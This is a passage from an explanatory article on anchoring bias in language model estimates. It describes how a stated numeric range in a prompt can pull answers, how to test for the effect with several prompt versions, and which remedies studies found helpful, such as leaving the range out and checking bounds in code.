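Bose gives two interpretations. The model may copy the number mechanically whenever it has no answer of its own. Or it may be using the only information it has, which is arguably the rational thing to do. A standard rule for combining an estimate with an outside figure shows why these results can't separate the two. If both have independent, unbiased errors, the best weight for the outside figure is

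w = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

where σ is the typical error of the model's own estimate and τ is that of the outside figure. When the model knows the answer, σ is 0 and so is w. When it knows nothing, σ is enormous and w is close to 1. A perfectly rational model that trusted the anchor would therefore produce the same two results as one that copied numbers whenever it was stuck.

The interpretations differ for questions where the model knows something but not everything. If the outside figure is typically off by 20 hours, the model should give it a weight of 0.2 when its own estimate is typically off by 10 hours, 0.5 when it is off by 20, and 0.8 when it is off by 40. A rational model's index should rise gradually as its own error grows, while a mechanical one's might jump from 0 to 1. Bose's design allows for such questions, which are also the most like an estimate for a real project, but the experiment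 did not include any.

However, the model may have had information besides the anchor. It occasionally rejected an implausibly small anchor, which suggests that it could make a rough estimate without the anchor. If so, the best answer would usually lie between that estimate and the anchor, and a median index near 1 may mean that the model relied too much on the anchor.

The median of 0 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because almost half of the answers could have moved without changing it. All of these results come from one model at one temperature setting.

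### Where models and people are alike

Most people and most models move their estimates towards an anchor, and both move further when they are less certain. For people, the evidence for the effect of uncertainty is that knowledge reduces anchoring. For models, it comes from Bose's comparison of known and invented quantities and from Owusu and Feldman's measurements of certainty.

The size of the effect is harder to compare between models and people. Bose uses a human index of about 0.49, from Jacowitz and Kahneman's work, and concludes that the model lacks the partial reliance on anchors that people show when they have partial knowledge. The experiment didn't test partial knowledge, so the model may have had no opportunity to show it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same index of 0.49 with Jhang's reliable source, but this average doesn't establish that it relied partially on the anchor in each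 answer. A model that ignored the anchor on half the questions and copied it on the other half would also score about 0.5.

Similar behaviour does not prove a shared cause either. A model could anchor because it has read about anchoring experiments and acts out the expected result. Bose found something like this with conformity. When several scripted participants gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line, gpt-oss-120b never followed them in an ordinary task, but did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the famous experiment. Naming the anchoring study had no such effect on known facts, where the median index stayed at 0. Imitation is therefore an unlikely explanation for this model's anchoring.

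Models may also follow a number near a question because, in their training text, such a number is often a good clue to the answer. Training could teach them to do this without any of the mental steps that psychologists propose for people. The internal mechanism may also differ between models that anchor, as Owusu and colleagues found when they compared the circuits of Llama and Qwen models.

The best remedy depends on why the model follows the range. Telling the model that the range comes from a template should help only if it treats the maximum as evidence. If the number affects the estimate regardless of its source, leaving the range out would be safer.

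## How can one test for the effect and reduce it?

One can check whether a stated range changes a model's estimates by sending it the same question many times. Good test questions have a known answer that the model is unlikely to have memorised, such as the hours logged for a company's own finished projects. Public facts are riskier because the model may already know them. In Jhang's pilot, four of the six combinations of model and settings got 70% to 85% of the answers right without any anchor. Owusu and colleagues note that confident models tend to resist anchors even when their answers are wrong. Easy questions can therefore hide an effect that would appear in real use.

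### Five versions of each question

Suppose a model's baseline estimate for a finished project is 40 hours. The test then needs these five prompts:

| Version | Line about the range |
|---|---|
| No range | none |
| Tight range | "Answer between 20 and 80." |
| Wide range | "Answer between 10 and 500." |
| Raised ceiling | "Answer between 10 and 1,000." |
| Lowered floor | "Answer between 1 and 500." |

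Apart from the range, the baseline prompt is the same as the prompt being tested, including any format instruction such as "Reply with a number of hours only." If only the tested prompt had that instruction, its wording could cause a difference that looks like an effect of the range.

The tight range runs from half the baseline estimate to twice that estimate. If it were built around the true value instead, the model could do well just by answering near the middle. The wide range is the same for every project, as it would be in a company template. All the baselines should lie between 10 and 500 hours, since a model that answers 500 instead of 700 may only be following the instruction. A few baselines near 300 help distinguish a pull toward the midpoint from a pull toward the maximum.

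Each run needs a new conversation. Ten runs per version are a reasonable start, but adding questions usually helps more than adding runs. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, put 54 forecasting questions to GPT-4 and GPT-4o 30 times each, and in 78 of the 108 cases the answers hardly varied. Some other models vary more. When Jhang repeated 40 single-answer prompts from the anchoring experiment, gpt-6.1-sol gave the same number both times for 37 of them, and gpt-oss-120b for only 14. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, restating the numbers in the prompt lowered anchoring on all five anchoring questions, but five questions were too few for a significant result, even with seven models and ten runs of each question.

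### What to compute

The starting point is the median answer for each version of each question. Four measures then cover the main possibilities:

- Shift from the baseline = ln(answer with the range / baseline answer)
- Error against the truth = ln(answer / true value)
- Share of answers at a bound = answers exactly equal to the minimum or maximum / all valid answers
- Response to moving one bound = change in ln(answer) / change in ln(bound)

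The last measure is an anchoring index, calculated for one bound at a time. It is 0 if the bound has no influence and 1 if doubling the bound doubles the answer. In the logarithmic version of the two-pull formula, the index values for the ceiling and the floor are the two pulls. Answers outside the range need a separate count, because dropping them would change the median.

### An invented example

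The numbers in this example are made up. A project took 50 hours, and a model estimated its length 20 times with each prompt.

| Range | Median answer | Shift from baseline | Error against the truth | Answers at a bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | – | −20% | – |
| 20 to 80 | 44 | +10% | −12% | 5% |
| 10 to 500 | 60 | +50% | +20% | 0% |
| 10 to 1,000 | 67 | +68% | +34% | 0% |
| 1 to 500 | 58 | +45% | +16% | 0% |

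(The table gives shifts and errors as percentages because they are easier to read than logarithms.)

The response to the ceiling is ln(67/60) / ln(1,000/500), or 0.16. The response to the floor is ln(60/58) / ln(10/1), or about 0.01. This imaginary model's estimate is therefore sensitive to the maximum but barely affected by the minimum. The model also doesn't treat hours like a score on a rating scale. If its answer had stayed at the same relative position in the range, doubling the ceiling would have raised it from 60 to about 111 instead of 67.

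The wide range raised the estimate by half, from 10 hours too low to 10 hours too high, so the size of the error stayed the same. The tight range also raised the estimate, and made it more accurate. The shifts alone don't show how either range affected accuracy.

One project can't establish a general effect, but with 40 projects, one can count how many answers rose. If the range had no effect, 30 or more rises out of 40 would happen by chance only about once in a thousand tests. Running the baseline prompt twice also helps, because it shows how much the answers vary with the same prompt.

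### Telling the model to think harder or ignore the number

The obvious way to reduce anchoring is to add an instruction to the prompt. Lou and Sun tested four such instructions on 12 questions from a forecasting game. In one question, the model had to predict the temperature in Ottawa on a coming Sunday. The prompt gave last Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and a prediction of either 60°F or 76°F, attributed to someone from the company behind the game. The four instructions were to reason step by step, to state general principles first, to ignore the expert's prediction, and to reflect on the answer and correct it.

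The table gives the gap between the average answers after the two predictions, divided by the gap between the predictions. Each figure is the median across the 12 questions, calculated from Lou and Sun's results.

| Instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Reason step by step | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| State principles first | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.91 | 0.97 |
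| Reflect and correct | 0.94 | 0.86 |

None of the instructions made much difference. The models may have had good reason to follow an expert, but that doesn't explain why they kept doing so when the prompt told them not to. Both models are old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

Later results are more mixed. Huang and colleagues found that reasoning models were the least anchored of the models they tested but still showed the effect. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* found no reliable benefit from longer reasoning.

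The evidence on instructions to ignore something is harder to summarise. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models 520 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each answer with the model's answer to the same case without the person's race and gender. For each answer, they measured the gap between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no". The table shows the average difference in that gap between the two versions of a case.

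| What the prompt added | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Estimate what you would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A version of the case without them, in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Some of these additions reduced the average difference between groups, but all of them moved individual answers further from those the model gave when it didn't have the information. Starting a new conversation that left the information out did work. Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool for doing this themselves, but even when told to ignore race and gender, the models used it in only 24% to 30% of cases.

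Jhang's results for newer models are more encouraging. The models read about a situation, learned how it had turned out, and estimated how likely that outcome had been. Compared with its estimates before learning the outcome, gpt-6.1-sol's estimates were about 46 percentage points higher without an instruction to set the outcome aside and about 2 points lower with it. For gpt-oss-120b, the instruction reduced the difference from about 50 points to almost 0. However, without the instruction, the models may have taken the question to mean how likely the outcome was now that it had happened. In that case, the instruction mostly made the question clearer.

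None of these experiments used a stated range, so telling a current model to ignore the range might work, but it makes more sense to leave the range out.

### Showing a low and a high number together

Lou and Sun also put both experts' predictions in one prompt. Of these remedies, this is the most similar to stating a range. On eight of the 12 questions, one prediction was below GPT-4's usual answer and the other was above it. With both in the prompt, GPT-4's answers stayed very close to its usual ones. For Ottawa, for example, its average answer was 68.5°F, compared with 68°F without any prediction.

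In that example, 68 is also the midpoint of 60 and 76, so a pull to the midpoint would have given the same result. But GPT-4 stayed close to its usual answer even on questions where the two predictions had shifted its answer by unequal amounts. On one such question, its usual answer was 3,078, and its step-by-step answers averaged 2,695 with one prediction and 3,738 with the other. With both predictions, the average was 3,078 again.

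On the other four questions, both predictions raised the answer, and showing them together did not help. For one of these questions, GPT-4 usually answered 6, but 10 when it saw both predictions.

This suggests that two numbers need not distort an estimate that lies between them. But it is weak evidence about "Answer between 0 and 500", because the predictions were fairly close to the usual answer and the prompt also contained a relevant fact the model could use, such as last Sunday's temperature. A question about a new project often has no such fact.

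### Asking for several estimates

One can also try averaging several estimates, in the hope that they won't all err in the same direction. Jhang's experiment with random and reliable anchors, set at the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5, also tested this. The model gave either one answer or five estimates with weights that added up to 1, and Jhang took the weighted average of the five. The table compares the two formats by their average anchoring index on the logarithmic scale.

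| Model | Random number, one answer | Random number, five estimates | Reliable source, one answer | Reliable source, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
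| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | 0.34 | −0.37 | 0.60 |

Using five estimates did not reliably weaken anchoring, and sometimes made a model follow a trusted number more closely. Most models had almost no anchoring on random numbers to remove. Qwen3-8B had the most, and its index fell by 0.61, but the 95% interval for that change runs from a fall of 1.99 to a rise of 0.77. The only reduction whose interval excludes zero was a tiny one, for Gemini at high effort. When the number came from a reliable source, the index rose for every model, and the intervals for three of them exclude zero.

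One reason may be that the model writes all five estimates in a single response, so they aren't independent. gpt-6.1-sol gave estimates from 0.5% to 5% when asked how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. The weighted average of these estimates was 1.925%, and the model had answered 2% when asked for a single estimate.

The format had mixed effects on Jhang's other tasks, too. In one, the model was told that something had happened and then gave the probability that it had, which should have been 100%. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's average error by 10.7 percentage points but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2.

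A later experiment with four models, including Qwen3-8B, compared four ways of asking for probabilities that have an exact answer. The average error was 5.1 points when the model gave a single answer, 0.8 when it first wrote out the arithmetic, 7.8 when it listed several candidates, and 10.5 when it also gave them weights. Asking for weights raised the error by changing the candidates, since an unweighted average of the same candidates had almost the same error.

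Writing out the arithmetic is very effective when the prompt contains everything needed for the calculation. A project's length can't be calculated from a formula, so this result is consistent with Lou and Sun's experiment, in which step-by-step reasoning failed.

### Adding detail and averaging over prompts

Prompt-writing advice often recommends more detail. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested this advice with 45 models and over 2.8 million responses. The researchers wrote 220 decision scenarios for eight biases, including anchoring, and presented each at five levels of detail. The most detailed version added true background information.

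More detail reduced most of the biases, by up to 14.9%, but increased one of them, blaming behaviour on someone's character instead of their circumstances, by up to 8.8%. The largest reduction was for availability bias, judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, so we shouldn't expect as large a reduction for anchoring. The models also chose between options instead of estimating a number freely. Giving more detail is still sensible for estimates, because facts about a project should make the model less uncertain, and uncertain models are easier to anchor.

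One wording is unlikely to work best for every model. Brucks and Toubia (2025, *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*) had GPT-4 decide which of two sets of items was closer to a third. They varied the labels, order and wording to make 32 prompts for each comparison. GPT-4 chose the option labelled B over the one labelled C 74% of the time, although the labels had nothing to do with the items.

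GPT-4 was most biased with the labels A, B and C, and Llama 3.1 was most biased with the symbols #, % and *. Asking for a reason made GPT-4 less likely to favour the first option but GPT-3 more likely to. Telling GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 that the order and labels were random did not help, so there is reason to doubt that telling a model "this range comes from a template" would be enough to reduce anchoring.

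Averaging over all the versions removed the effects of order and labels. This works because every version has an opposite, so each item comes first as often as it comes second. A range from 0 to 500 has no opposite, so if ranges up to 300, 500 and 1,000 all push a 40-hour estimate up, the average of the resulting estimates will also be too high. Averaging over different wordings is still useful in the test because it prevents one unusual sentence from deciding the result.

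### Correcting for a model's favourite numbers

Instead of changing the prompt, one can correct the model's output. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, first measure which numbers a model favours when there is nothing to judge. They ask for a random whole number within the rating scale in ten different wordings and average the probabilities. An unbiased model would give every score the same probability, so the correction for a score y is

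B(y) = ln(1 / number of scores) − ln P_random(y)

On a scale from 0 to 5, each score should have a probability of 1/6. If the model picks 3 half the time, B(3) is −1.10. If it picks 0 only 2% of the time, B(0) is 2.12. When the model then rates a text, Asato and colleagues add λ × B(y) to the raw value behind each score's probability, which makes 3 less likely and 0 more likely. They choose λ, the strength of the correction, using texts that people have already rated. The final rating is the average of the scores weighted by their corrected probabilities.

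The experiments tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on four rating tasks. The table shows the mean squared error for the version that includes the task instructions in the request for random numbers. The last two columns leave out Llama-3.1-8B, which had very large errors on some tasks before the correction.

| Task | Uncorrected | Corrected | Uncorrected, without Llama | Corrected, without Llama |
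|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of answers | 1.75 | 1.69 | 1.79 | 1.72 |
| Coherence of summaries | 2.15 | 1.02 | 1.48 | 0.99 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 3.01 | 1.57 | 1.48 | 1.40 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 2.86 | 1.21 | 1.83 | 1.18 |

The correction clearly helped with summaries and relatedness. For similarity, most of the gain came from Llama. An older method, which measures a model's bias by giving it an empty input such as "N/A", had a slightly lower average error than the correction on both sentence tasks, relatedness and similarity.

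This correction suits rating scales, where the range has to stay in the prompt. Another option for these scales is to explain what their ends mean, as the "Explicit Max" prompt does. The correction is harder to apply to estimates in hours. The user needs access to the model's token probabilities, and a range from 0 to 500 has 501 whole numbers, most of which take several tokens in models that write one digit at a time. A model might almost never pick 487 at random, and the correction would then make 487 much more likely for every project, whatever its size.

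### Leaving the range out and checking it in code

For a quantity with a unit, the simplest remedy is to leave the minimum and maximum out of the prompt, so they can't anchor the model's estimate, and have the program check the answer against them afterwards.

Common tools often put the bounds in the prompt. For example, the R package tidyprompt has a function, *answer_as_numeric*, that asks a model for a number. It accepts a minimum and a maximum, and by default it includes them in the instruction it adds to the prompt. The setting add_instruction_to_prompt can turn this instruction off, but the documentation recommends doing so only for debugging. Without the instruction, the model may reply in a full sentence, which fails the check and triggers a retry. It is better to leave the minimum and maximum empty, which keeps the request for a bare number, and to check the bounds in a separate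 line of code.

Nobody seems to have measured how much this improves estimates of real quantities. The closest evidence is another of Jhang's experiments, in which four models gave probabilities for three options, exactly one of them true. One prompt required the probabilities to add up to 100%. Another left out this rule, and Jhang rescaled the answers afterwards. Leaving out the rule reduced the average error from 8.7 to 7.4 percentage points (the 95% interval for the reduction was 0.3 to 2.4 points). The totals were no further from 100% without the rule (101.1% on average) than with it (102.6%). The rule concerned a sum, so the result may not apply to a minimum and maximum.

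If the maximum reflects a real fact about the project, leaving out the range withholds that fact from the model. Stating the fact directly, for example "the client has paid for 60 hours", is clearer than implying it in a format instruction.

The model may also have used the range to infer what kind of number to give. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, one model gave a raw quantity, such as a percentage, instead of the number of an option in 7.2% of its responses. Similarly, a model might estimate a 40-hour project in minutes and answer 2,400, or in working days and answer 5. Checking that the answer is between 0 and 500 would catch the 2,400 but not the 5. Asking for the unit along with the number, as in "40 hours", makes both mistakes visible.

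Retries can undo the benefit. If the program replies "Your answer must be at most 500", the range is back in the conversation, along with the rejected answer, which could also act as an anchor. Sending the original prompt again in a new conversation is safer.

Repeating the question until an answer falls within the limit lowers the average estimate. Suppose the maximum is 500 hours and five runs give 300, 400, 450, 600 and 750. Their mean is 500, but the mean of the three within the limit is only 383. A program can avoid this by taking the median of all five, 450, and checking only that. If the median is above 500, either the estimate or the limit is probably wrong, and a person should look at both before the program changes the number.
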